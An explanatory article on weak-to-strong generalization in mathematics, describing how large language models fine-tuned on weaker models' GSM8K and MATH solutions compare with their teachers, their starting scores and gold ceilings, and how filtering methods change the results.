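# Fine-tuning strong language models on mathematical solutions written by weaker models

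## How a weaker model can teach a stronger one mathematics, and how success is measured

A small or inaccurate language model, the weak teacher, writes step-by-step solutions to a set of mathematics problems. Researchers then fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, to reproduce those solutions. Many of the solutions are wrong, and the simplest version of the procedure, plain weak fine-tuning, leaves the wrong ones in. In many experiments the student still ends up more accurate than its teacher, sometimes by a wide margin and sometimes barely.

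The procedure grew out of research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer current models largely by having people judge their outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. If models become much more capable than the people supervising them, those people will be in the weak teacher's position. Researchers simulate that situation by having a small model teach a large one, and mathematics is convenient for this because a program can check the final answers.

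### What the training does

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, which produces a pretrained model, or base model. It continues text well but follows requests unreliably. Further training on requests paired with good responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. The difference matters here because a pretrained model can have considerable mathematical ability that it doesn't show when given only a question.

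Supervised fine-tuning is additional training on written examples. For a problem $x$ and a written solution made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The model learns to give each token of the solution a higher probability, given the problem and the preceding tokens. The formula does not depend on whether the solution is correct.

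The weaker models write chain-of-thought solutions, which give the reasoning steps before the final answer. Training on these steps improves accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on step-by-step solutions to grade-school problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained the same model to write only the final answer, it solved 5.2%.

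*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) reproduces a problem in which Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak teacher overlooked the word "twice", computed 10+5 and answered 15. The correct answer is 2\*10+5, or 25. Plain weak fine-tuning puts the teacher's solution into the training set unchanged, which trains the student to write "10+5" where "2\*10" belongs. But most of the solution is fine, and the student learns from that too. The addition is correct, the sentence names the quantity that the question asks for, and the answer comes at the end in the expected form.

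Researchers generate solutions from a trained model by greedy decoding or by sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it produces one solution per problem. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so ten samples can give ten different solutions. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. Test scores usually come from one greedy solution per problem. Some papers also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is right. A high pass@k is much easier to reach than a high greedy score, so the two should not be compared as if they measured the same thing.

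### GSM8K and MATH

This work often uses two public problem sets. One is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released with their paper. Human writers composed both the problems and the solutions. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution calculates 4\*2 = 8 dozen, 8\*12 = 96 cookies, and 96/16 = 6 cookies each. Problems take two to eight such steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. There are 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that invalidate them.

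MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and each has a difficulty level from 1 (the easiest for humans in that subject) to 5 (the hardest). Many experiments test on a subset of 500 problems that leans towards the hard end, with 43 at level 1 and 134 at level 5.

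A gold solution is one that comes with the dataset and has a correct final answer. Solutions are graded only on their final answer. For GSM8K, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses a typical method, in which a program extracts the last number in the model's text and counts the problem as solved if that number exactly matches the correct answer. For MATH, the answer is in a marked box, and the checker ignores harmless differences in notation, such as 0.5 versus 1/2. A model can therefore reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still be marked correct. In one batch of teacher solutions that Yang and colleagues examined, 89.8% had the right answer, but only 72.5% of a sample had no errors in the steps, according to GPT-4o.

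Neither set is hard for current frontier models. In 2021 the language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH, and they calculated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the top five models on the 500-problem version at 98.2% to 99.2%, too close together to rank. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that a model first scored above 90% on GSM8K about three years after the benchmark's release. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running its MATH test on new models (*MATH 500*, 2026).

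So the two sets are no longer very useful for measuring frontier models. They still work as controlled tests if the teacher and the student both get a fair number of the problems wrong. The answers are known, gold solutions exist for comparison, and MATH is already sorted by difficulty. But both sets have been on the internet for years, so a student may have seen some test problems in pretraining. Scores also depend on the details of the test. OpenAI's o3 has 99.2% in the list that Akhtar and colleagues compiled and 94.6% at Vals AI, which used its own prompt and its own sample of 500 problems. It is therefore safest to compare a student with its teacher using scores from the same paper.

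### Where the design comes from

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the experimental design at OpenAI in December 2023. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher. Have it label a separate set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels, errors included. This is the strong student.
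3. Fine-tune the same large model on the correct labels instead. Its score, the gold ceiling, stands for what the student could do with good supervision.

The experiments covered 22 language tasks, all converted to a choice between two classes; chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best next move; and reward modelling, where it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. Students beat their teachers almost everywhere, but the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that they closed varied a lot. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically closed about half the gap. In chess, the share was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were near in size. In reward modelling, it was usually around 10%. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own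 predictions helped greatly on the language tasks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Burns and colleagues suggested that a large pretrained model may already have the ability it needs, so the teacher's weak labels only have to make clear which task to apply it to. But the loss trains the student to imitate those labels, so with unlimited data it should copy its teacher perfectly, including the mistakes, and do no better than the teacher. In the experiments, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have picked up some of the errors. In reward modelling, when the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Yet larger students reproduced fewer of the teacher's errors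 than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to do so.

### When the label is a whole solution

Yang and colleagues applied this design to mathematics by dividing the training problems into two halves, of 7,000 each for GSM8K (including some extra problems to reach that number) and 6,000 each for MATH. The teacher trained on the gold solutions to the first half and then wrote solutions to the second. The student trained only on the second half's problems with the teacher's solutions. To measure the gold ceiling, they separately trained the same student model on the gold solutions to the second half. Keeping the halves apart prevents the teacher from reproducing gold solutions it has memorised.

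The student is trained on chain-of-thought solutions, though, rather than two-class labels. A two-class label can be wrong in only one way, and a coin toss is right half the time. A solution may run to a hundred tokens or more, with no list of alternatives to choose from, so guessing almost never works. It can go wrong at one step and be sound everywhere else, like the one about the roommates, or reach the right answer through a false step. Accuracy is therefore a cruder measure of a teacher here than in a two-class task. A teacher that is 40% accurate gets the same score whether the other 60% of its solutions are nearly right or nonsense.

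A mistake can also spread further in a written solution than in a class label. Cobbe and colleagues noted that their models could not correct themselves partway through a solution, and that solutions which went off course soon became unrecoverable. A student that learned from its teacher to misread a question would get the problem wrong even if its arithmetic was good. But a written solution also shows the student how long to reason, how small to make the steps and how to present the answer, which a class label cannot. The student can benefit from this even when the mathematics is wrong, so some of what looks like better reasoning after training may be better presentation.

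Not all of the remedies carry over to mathematics either. The confidence term that worked well on the language tasks relies on a fixed set of labels, and Yang and colleagues point out that free-form solutions have no such set.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarised each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{teacher score}}{\text{gold ceiling} - \text{teacher score}}$$

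Suppose the teacher solves 40% of the test problems, and the student solves 55% after training on the teacher's solutions and 70% after training on gold solutions. The student scores 15 points higher than its teacher, out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. The PGR is 0% when a student only matches its teacher and 100% when it reaches the ceiling set by training on gold solutions.

PGR can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) report a two-class reading task on which the teacher scored 64.91% and the ceiling was 89.91%. A student they trained with the confidence term scored 62.22%, below its teacher, for a PGR of about −11%. PGR exceeds 100% when a student scores above the gold ceiling, which Yang and colleagues saw on the hardest MATH problems with a more elaborate method than plain weak fine-tuning.

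PGR becomes unreliable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. If the two are 4 points apart on the 500-problem MATH test, with scores near 15%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.6 points. A chance change of that size in the student's score shifts PGR by 40 percentage points. Yang and colleagues calculated PGR but found its variation between teachers uninformative, and they relied on test accuracy in their main results. That seems the right choice when the gaps are small.

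### Beating the teacher and improving the student

PGR's second weakness is that its formula leaves out the student's starting score, measured before any training on the teacher's solutions. For mathematics, this is probably the more serious weakness. The two invented students below have the same teacher, and both starting scores come from a prompt with four worked examples.

| | Student A | Student B |
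|---|---|---|
| Teacher score | 40% | 40% |
| Starting score | 20% | 62% |
| Score after training | 55% | 55% |
| Gold ceiling | 70% | 70% |
| PGR | 50% | 50% |
| Change through training | +35 points | −7 points |

Both students beat the teacher by 15 points and have a PGR of 50%. Training on the teacher's solutions greatly improved student A, but it made student B worse at solving mathematics problems.

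Capable models could plausibly be like student B. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt on seven of their language tasks. For the largest models, prompting did about as well as fine-tuning on many of these tasks. Yang and colleagues found in preliminary tests that Llama 3 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, already showed most of its ability on GSM8K and MATH when its prompt contained examples, and that fine-tuning added little or did harm.

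A model's score before fine-tuning is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt that produced it. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B solved 12.36% of GSM8K when Yang and colleagues gave it only the question, and 18.35% when they added an instruction to think step by step. It solved 56.48% with weak in-context prompting, which puts four of a weak teacher's solutions in the prompt. Almost any training looks successful when compared with the 12.36% score. Weak in-context prompting is the most demanding baseline of the three, and it is fair because it uses the same teacher as the fine-tuning and needs no gold solutions.

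Judging a case takes four numbers:

- the teacher's score;
- the student's starting score, along with the prompt behind it;
- the student's score after training on the teacher's solutions;
- the gold ceiling.

Comparing the first and third shows whether the student beat its teacher, and comparing the second and third shows whether training improved the student. The gold ceiling shows how much more the same student gained from correct solutions to the same problems.

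## Llama 2 70B taught by three smaller models

Yang and colleagues published the first full test of this procedure on mathematics in July 2024. A month earlier, Guo and Yang (2024) had reported a smaller test in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, training students of 7 to 13 billion parameters on weaker models' answers to GSM8K problems. They asked for the numerical answer on the first line and a brief explanation on the second, so the explanation couldn't help a model find the answer. The scores were very low. A Llama 2 7B teacher solved 5.8% of the test problems, and its three students solved between 5.9% and 7.1%. In a fourth pairing, a Mistral 7B teacher solved 11.6% and its student, Llama 3 8B, solved 9.2%. No student scored above 12.6%, even when trained on gold solutions.

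Yang and colleagues put the reasoning before the answer and used a much larger student, Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2023. Three small pretrained models each served as its teacher in turn: Gemma 2B from Google, Llama 2 7B from Meta, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral. All four models are now old. *Llama 2* (2023), the report that introduced both Meta models, gives the 70B version a score of 13.5% on MATH, where today's best models solve nearly every problem. The experiment is therefore evidence about a student that found grade-school problems moderately hard and could solve few competition problems.

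### How the teachers and the student trained

Each teacher trained on gold solutions to one half of the problems and wrote the student's training solutions for the other half. Each half had 7,000 problems for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH. The MATH halves are so large because Yang and colleagues tested on the 500-problem subset and split the other 12,000 problems, including 4,500 from the official test set, between the teacher and the student.

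The researchers updated all of the teachers' parameters. For the student they used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The student's training made two passes through the GSM8K solutions and three through the MATH solutions.

Training on the gold solutions made the teachers much better at GSM8K. Gemma 2B rose from 17.7% to about 25%, Llama 2 7B from 14.6% to about 34%, and Mistral 7B from 35.4% to about 60%. The earlier scores come from *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its model, which used a different test set-up. The gains are therefore approximate, but they are too large for the difference in set-up to explain. Llama 2 7B improved most in relative terms and overtook Gemma 2B.

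### Grade-school problems

This is how the student did on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems after plain weak fine-tuning:

| Teacher | Teacher score | Student score | Margin over teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 25.17% | 29.04% | +3.87 points | 8.27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.81% | 42.38% | +8.57 points | 22.47% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.51% | 61.33% | +1.82 points | 14.63% |

Working backwards from any of the three PGR values gives a gold ceiling of about 72%, or 949 problems.

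The student beat its teacher each time, and a better teacher produced a better student. The student's margin over its teacher more than doubled from Gemma to Llama 2 7B, but then shrank to under 2 points with Mistral, a difference of 24 problems that is small enough to be mostly chance. Mistral's margin was small partly because only 12 points separated this teacher from the ceiling, but PGR, the share of that gap the student recovered, also rose and then fell.

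Little can be concluded from the peak in the middle, because the three teachers differ in size, maker and accuracy all at once, and the results can't show which of these differences mattered. For example, Llama 2 7B is the only teacher from the student's model family, and its writing style may be easier for the student to learn from.

Llama 2 70B scored within 9 points of each teacher after training on that teacher's solutions. Its three scores spanned 32 points, although the 7,000 training questions were the same each time. When trained on Gemma's solutions, it scored 43 points lower than when trained on gold solutions.

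### The student before training

Plain weak fine-tuning looks much worse compared with the student's own starting score. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B solved 56.48% of the GSM8K test problems (about 745) under weak in-context prompting with four random solutions from Gemma. After fine-tuning on 7,000 of Gemma's solutions, it solved 29.04% (383).

Nobody checked the four example solutions, and most were probably wrong, since the teacher solves only a quarter of the problems. They still seem to have done almost no damage. The student scored about as well with them as in Meta's own report, where Llama 2 70B scored 56.8%. *Gemini* (2023), a Google report that reproduces this figure, attributes it to a prompt with five examples. In PGR terms, prompting recovered 67% of the gap between Gemma and the gold ceiling, and fine-tuning recovered 8%.

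The same training looks like a success when compared with the student's score without examples, which was 18.35%, because it gained nearly 11 points. Yang and colleagues left the scores without examples out of their main results because they were far below the scores with examples. They took these low scores as a sign that the model had abilities it wasn't yet using. If so, training on Gemma's 7,000 solutions brought out much less of that ability than putting four of them in a prompt.

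The two better teachers produced better students. The student that learned from Llama 2 7B scored 42.38%, still 14 points below the prompted model, while the one that learned from Mistral scored 61.33%, about 5 points above it. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the prompted model's 56.48% comes from Gemma's examples and Mistral's might have worked better. When Yang and colleagues chose four of Gemma's examples carefully instead of at random, the prompted model reached 64.06%, higher than plain weak fine-tuning achieved with any of the three teachers. They add that good examples are difficult to find when the correct answers are unknown, and they leave that problem to others.

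In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on the teachers' solutions that Yang and colleagues had generated. Both students are chat models that answer a bare question properly, so their starting scores aren't artificially low like Llama 2 70B's. GPT-4o graded the answers and gave credit only if both the reasoning and the final answer matched the answer key. Plain weak fine-tuning failed to improve GPT-3.5-Turbo on either GSM8K or MATH with any of the three teachers, and it often made the model substantially worse. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, similarly reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from its weak teachers.

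Somerstep and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if the trained student outperforms the same model before training. In the GSM8K experiment, the student taught by Gemma falls far short of that standard when the untrained model has examples in its prompt, but meets it when the untrained model is given only the question.

### Training only on solutions with correct answers

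One obvious possible cause is the large number of wrong solutions in the training set. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed every teacher solution with a wrong final answer and trained the student on the rest. This filtering serves only as a diagnosis, because the experiment is meant to imitate a situation where the correct answers are unknown.

They ran a parallel test with solutions that the student had written itself. The untrained Llama 2 70B, with four of a teacher's solutions in its prompt, solved the same training problems, and Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own output. The GSM8K scores after each kind of training were as follows:

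| Teacher | Teacher's solutions, all | Teacher's solutions, correct answers only | Student's own solutions, all | Student's own solutions, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 29.04% | 46.40% | 58.61% | 63.86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.38% | 54.21% | 59.14% | 64.29% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.33% | 67.55% | 62.32% | 66.64% |

Removing the wrong solutions helped with every teacher, even though it left a much smaller training set. If Gemma was roughly as accurate on the training problems as on the test, only about 1,800 of its 7,000 solutions remained. The gain was 17 points with Gemma, 12 with Llama 2 7B and 6 with Mistral, so it was largest for the teacher with the most wrong solutions. After the removal, PGR rises with the teacher's accuracy, from 45% to 53% to 65%, which suggests that the uneven pattern in plain weak fine-tuning was related to how harmful each teacher's errors were.

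Still, wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. When trained only on Gemma's correct answers, the student scored 46.40%, 10 points lower than with four unchecked examples in a prompt. It scored 58.61% after training on all of its own solutions, including the incorrect ones.

That last comparison is confounded because Llama 2 70B is better at math than Gemma, so its solutions were probably right more often, and on harder problems. A better test of whether it matters which model wrote a solution would compare two models' solutions to the same problems with the same final answers. The method that Yang and colleagues proposed as an improvement on plain weak fine-tuning happens to produce such pairs.

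### Agreement between teacher and student

The method has two stages and needs no correct answers. In the first, the teacher and the prompted student both solve the training problems, and only problems on which their final answers agree are kept for training. On GSM8K, between 88% and 92% of the agreed answers were right. The student then trains on the teacher's solutions to these problems, its own solutions, or both. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues repeated the process once with the improved students. The best student from this stage scored 60.12% with Gemma as the teacher, 63.76% with Llama 2 7B and 68.39% with Mistral. The second stage is preference training, which uses pairs of solutions to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The student trained on both kinds of solution writes ten new solutions to each problem, and if at least six give the same answer, that answer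 is treated as correct. Each pair consists of a teacher's solution with that answer, which is preferred, and a teacher's solution with a different answer, which is rejected. In the problem about the roommates, the teacher's "10+5" is rejected in favour of a solution that ends in 25. After this stage, the best scores were 64.52% with Gemma, 68.16% with Llama 2 7B and 72.18% with Mistral.

The first stage contains the cleaner comparison. When Gemma was the teacher, its solutions and the student's own covered the same problems and had the same final answers, 88% of them right. The reasoning was also about equally good. GPT-4o found no errors in 73.1% of a sample of Gemma's solutions and 73.8% of a sample of the student's. Yet the student scored 42.91% after one round of training on Gemma's solutions and 59.21% after training on its own. With Llama 2 7B as the teacher, the scores were 53.68%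 and 61.71%. With Mistral, they were nearly the same, at 65.96% and 65.43%.

A student can lose a lot of accuracy by copying a weak model's solutions, even when they are mostly correct. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn better from text that resembles what they would have written themselves. But training on its own solutions may have taught the student little, leaving it close to where it started, at 56.48%, while Gemma's solutions moved it further from that point.

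The size of the full method's gains also depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues emphasise that their first stage beat plain weak fine-tuning by 31 points with Gemma as the teacher. But it beat the prompted student by less than 4 points. After both stages, the student scored 64.52%, almost the same as the 64.06% it reached without training when given four well-chosen examples. Most of the method's advantage with this teacher therefore came from avoiding the damage that plain weak fine-tuning does. The result with Mistral is more impressive because the student scored 72.18%, slightly above the gold ceiling.

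The teacher's solutions did help in the second stage. With Llama 2 7B as the teacher, a form of preference training called DPO raised the student's score from 62.62% to 66.19%. When both solutions in every pair came from the student, the score fell slightly to 62.40%. The student seems to have learned from seeing the teacher's answers ranked, including wrong ones. It could not do this in plain weak fine-tuning, which trains it to copy every solution.

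### Competition problems

On MATH, plain weak fine-tuning did worse. Yang and colleagues report that Gemma scored 11.6% on the 500 test problems and its student 10.0%. Some of the other scores below, and the gold ceiling of 17.8%, are calculated from their PGR values.

| Teacher | Teacher score | Student score | Margin over teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.4% | 5.8% | +1.4 points | 10.45% |
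| Gemma 2B | 11.6% | 10.0% | −1.6 points | −25.81% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.6% | 14.4% | +0.8 points | 19.05% |

On MATH, Gemma 2B is well ahead of Llama 2 7B, the reverse of their order on GSM8K. It was already ahead before the experiment. In Google's report, Gemma 2B scores 11.8% on MATH and Llama 2 7B scores 2.5%, with four examples in the prompt. Training the teachers on 6,000 gold solutions seems to have improved these scores very little.

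Yang and colleagues treat the result with Gemma as evidence that plain weak fine-tuning falls short on difficult reasoning. But the PGR of −26% reflects a difference of only eight test problems, since the teacher solved 58 and the student 50, and chance alone could account for that. The other two students solved seven and four more problems than their teachers. A safer conclusion is that none of the three students performed very differently from its teacher.

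There is also little sign that the training improved the student. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B solved 7.2% of these problems when given no examples and told to think step by step. The version taught by Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower. The original model's published score with four examples in the prompt is 13.5%. Only the student taught by Mistral beat that, but the comparison is loose because the published score is for a different selection of MATH problems.

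These results are less surprising given how few of the training solutions were correct. Of the 6,000 MATH solutions from each teacher, 644 of Gemma's and 861 of Mistral's had the correct answer, so the student was learning from material that was wrong about nine times in ten. When Yang and colleagues trained it on only the correct solutions, it scored 15.6% instead of 10.0% with Gemma's and 16.6% instead of 14.4% with Mistral's. Both scores are within about 2 points of what the student achieved with 6,000 gold solutions, so the correct solutions worked nearly as well here as a gold set seven to nine times larger. On GSM8K, correct solutions from the same two teachers had fallen further short of gold solutions, by 26 and 4 points. The gaps may be smaller on MATH partly because gold solutions helped this student so little there.

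Filtering by agreement, which had worked well on grade-school problems, was much less effective. The prompted student agreed with Gemma on only 448 of the 6,000 problems and with Mistral on only 584. Yang and colleagues considered these sets too small to learn from, so they added randomly chosen solutions on which student and teacher disagreed, bringing the totals to 1,000 and 2,000. Only about a quarter to a third of the answers in the final sets were correct. The best first-stage students scored 14.0% with Llama 2 7B as teacher, 15.6% with Gemma and 14.8% with Mistral. Preference training with DPO then lowered the scores of the students that went on to the second stage, while ORPO, a variant of it, raised them to 15.0%, 16.0% and 17.0%.

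The paper contradicts itself on these first-stage scores. In the table that breaks results down by the kind of solution used in training, the student trained on both kinds scores 14.8% under Gemma and 14.2% under Mistral. In the table of second-stage results, these two starting scores are reversed. The PGR values fit the second version, since they imply a best score of 15.6% for Gemma and 14.8% for Mistral. Two rows of the breakdown therefore seem to have been swapped. However, in a separate table of results without the added solutions, two of Mistral's scores match its row in the breakdown, which suggests that the rows may be correct. The differences are small, and the contradiction doesn't affect plain weak fine-tuning.

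Yang and colleagues also compared results by difficulty level and found that the student outperformed its teacher most on easy problems. Llama 2 7B solved 6.98% of the level 1 problems, and Llama 2 70B solved more than 30% of them after learning from it. Level 1 has only 43 problems, so the teacher solved three and the student at least 13. The student's score probably comes from the two-stage method, because the student trained with plain weak fine-tuning solved only 29 problems across all five levels. Comparing the student with its teacher also doesn't show how many of the easy problems the student could have solved without any training.

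At levels 4 and 5, which make up more than half of the test, students from the two-stage method did better than the same model trained on gold solutions. Their overall scores were still lower, so they must have done worse on the easier levels. Yang and colleagues attribute the students' success on hard problems to learning from incorrect solutions.

### A newer pair of models on harder questions

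Since prompting alone brought out most of Llama 3 70B's ability on GSM8K and MATH, Yang and colleagues tested it on *OlympicArena* (2024), a set of very difficult questions published after the model's release. The questions cover several disciplines, so the results aren't about mathematics alone. Llama 3 70B was trained on solutions to 6,020 questions and tested on another 313. Its teacher was the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, which received no further training. No correct answers were available for the training questions, so there is no gold ceiling and no PGR.

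The teacher answered 37 test questions correctly (11.82%). After plain weak fine-tuning, the student answered 39 correctly (12.46%). This two-question difference is no evidence that the student had become better than the teacher.

Unlike on GSM8K, plain weak fine-tuning improved on the student's prompted score. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B answered only 27 questions correctly (8.63%) with four of the teacher's solutions in its prompt, and plain weak fine-tuning raised that by 12 questions. But the "strong" student started out less accurate than its "weak" teacher. It had almost nine times as many parameters, but only the teacher had already been through instruction tuning. In that respect the experiment resembles the ordinary practice of training a model on the output of a more accurate one, and it is weaker evidence about what happens when the student is the more capable of the two.

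The two-stage method produced a larger gain on these questions. Filtering by agreement left 746 of the teacher's solutions, and training on those gave 12.78% accuracy, about the same as training on all 6,020. After preference training, the student answered 49 questions correctly (15.65%), ten more than after plain weak fine-tuning.

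## Llama 3 and DeepSeek students, and the cost of removing hard problems

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on GSM8K and MATH solutions written by the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same pair used earlier on the OlympicArena questions. They also fine-tuned the pretrained DeepSeek 67B on solutions written by DeepSeek 7B Chat. For both students, they used the training questions and tests that Yang and colleagues had used for Llama 2 70B.

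Unlike Yang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues didn't train the teachers on gold solutions first. They used the chat models as released, partly because these write more natural answers. This changes what the gold ceiling measures, because the student learns from a chat model's explanations, while the same model trained for the gold ceiling learns from the datasets' own solutions. The two sets of texts therefore differ in style as well as in correctness. It is also less clear what the teachers had been trained on, because Meta and DeepSeek chose the data, which may have included problems from GSM8K or MATH.

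"Weak" now refers only to size. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a small chat model can outscore a large model that has only been pretrained, as the 8B teacher did on OlympicArena.

### Four pairs

The students made two passes through the teacher's solutions. Shi and colleagues updated all of the students' parameters, where Yang and colleagues had used LoRA. Plain weak fine-tuning gave these results:

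| Student and problem set | Teacher | Student | Gold ceiling | Margin over teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.36% | +0.4 points | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | +3.4 points | 36% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.36% | 62.39% | 75.66% | +14.03 points | 51% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | +5.4 points | 66% |

The paper's text gives Llama 3's score on MATH as 18.2%, but the table gives 27.2%. The table must be right, because the reported PGR of 36.17% follows from its figure. At 18.2%, the student would have scored below its teacher and had a PGR of about −60%. The error remains in the version that Shi and colleagues published at a conference in July 2025.

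All four students beat their teachers, but Llama 3 70B's margin on GSM8K was only five problems out of 1,319, which could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek 67B beat its teacher on GSM8K by 185 problems, a much larger margin than Llama 2 70B achieved with any of its three teachers.

DeepSeek 67B had a higher PGR than Llama 3 70B on both problem sets, even though its teacher was less accurate. Both students also had a higher PGR on MATH than on GSM8K, even though MATH is harder. Llama 3 70B, which had the more accurate teacher, still outscored DeepSeek 67B on both sets, but the two students are different models and might have scored differently even with equally accurate teachers.

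Part of the reversal comes from PGR's sensitivity to small gaps. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct was already within 73 problems of the gold ceiling, so 20 more correct answers would have raised its student's PGR from 7% to about 34%. The gap between the DeepSeek teacher and the ceiling on the same test was 27 percentage points. A high PGR can also reflect a small absolute gain, as on MATH, where the DeepSeek student's PGR of 66% represents 27 extra problems solved out of a possible 41.

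A comparison with Gemma 2B's 2024 results is more informative. On MATH, DeepSeek 7B Chat was about as accurate as Gemma 2B (11.4% against 11.6%), and their gold ceilings were similar (19.6% against 17.8%). Their students trained on the same 6,000 questions, but Gemma's student solved 50 of the 500 test problems (a PGR of −26%) and DeepSeek's solved 84 (a PGR of 66%). A difference of 34 problems is too large to attribute to chance.

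So the outcome depends on more than the teacher's accuracy and the difficulty of the problems. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the student model, how its parameters were updated, and how the teacher wrote its solutions. A chat model may explain its steps more fully than a small pretrained model trained on gold solutions. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which mattered.

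### No starting scores

Shi and colleagues don't report what either student scored before training. For Llama 3 70B, results published elsewhere suggest that this omission matters. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) reports that, before fine-tuning, the model scored 83.0% on GSM8K and 42.5% on MATH with a few worked examples in its prompt. Both scores exceed what it reached after plain weak fine-tuning, and even the gold ceilings.

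Differences between the two test set-ups account for some of this. The same report gives the teacher, Llama 3 8B Instruct, 79.6% on GSM8K and 30.0% on MATH, about 5 and 6 points more than Shi and colleagues found. If Shi and colleagues' set-up lowered the untrained student's scores by the same amounts, the untrained student would still score higher than its trained version, by about 3 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH. This correction is crude because a change of prompt or grading can affect a chat model and a pretrained model differently, but the result agrees with the preliminary tests that Yang and colleagues ran on the same model.

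After fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B probably beat its teacher on MATH but did worse than it had beforehand with a good prompt. It is unclear whether the same is true of DeepSeek 67B, although it beat its teacher by 14 points on GSM8K.

### Keeping only the problems on which the teacher agrees with itself

Shi and colleagues blame wrong solutions for the weak results and try to remove them without using the correct answers. Their filter relies on the fact that a model tends to repeat itself when it is right and to scatter when it is guessing. It works like this:

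1. The teacher writes ten solutions to each training problem, sampled at a temperature of 0.6.
2. A program counts the final answers and takes the most common one as the teacher's answer.
3. The share of the ten solutions that end in that answer is the teacher's confidence.
4. If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, the problem stays in the training set with that answer. If not, the problem is dropped.

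Suppose the teacher tries the problem about Bob's and John's roommates ten times and gets 25 six times, 15 three times and 20 once. Its confidence is 60%, so a threshold of 60% keeps the problem and a threshold of 70% removes it. Yang and colleagues also filtered by agreement, but they compared the teacher's answer with the student's, while this filter uses only the teacher's answers.

It can't catch every mistake. A teacher that overlooks "twice" in all ten attempts gets 15 every time and passes with full confidence.

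Besides filtering problems, the procedure uses the majority vote to improve the training labels, even on problems that no threshold would remove. In the example, the teacher's single most probable solution might have ended in 15, and the vote replaces that with 25. Shi and colleagues didn't train a student on the majority answers to all the problems, so the effects of the vote and the filter can't be separated in their results.

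| Threshold | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weak fine-tuning | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.39% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 79.37% | 27.2% | 68.68% | **21.2%** |
| 40% | 79.51% | 29.8% | 70.96% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 78.99% | 30.0% | 69.74% | 17.6% |
| 60% | 80.07% | 31.4% | 70.35% | 15.8% |
| 70% | **80.28%** | **34.4%** | **71.11%** | 16.4% |
| 80% | 80.06% | 33.2% | 69.14% | 15.0% |
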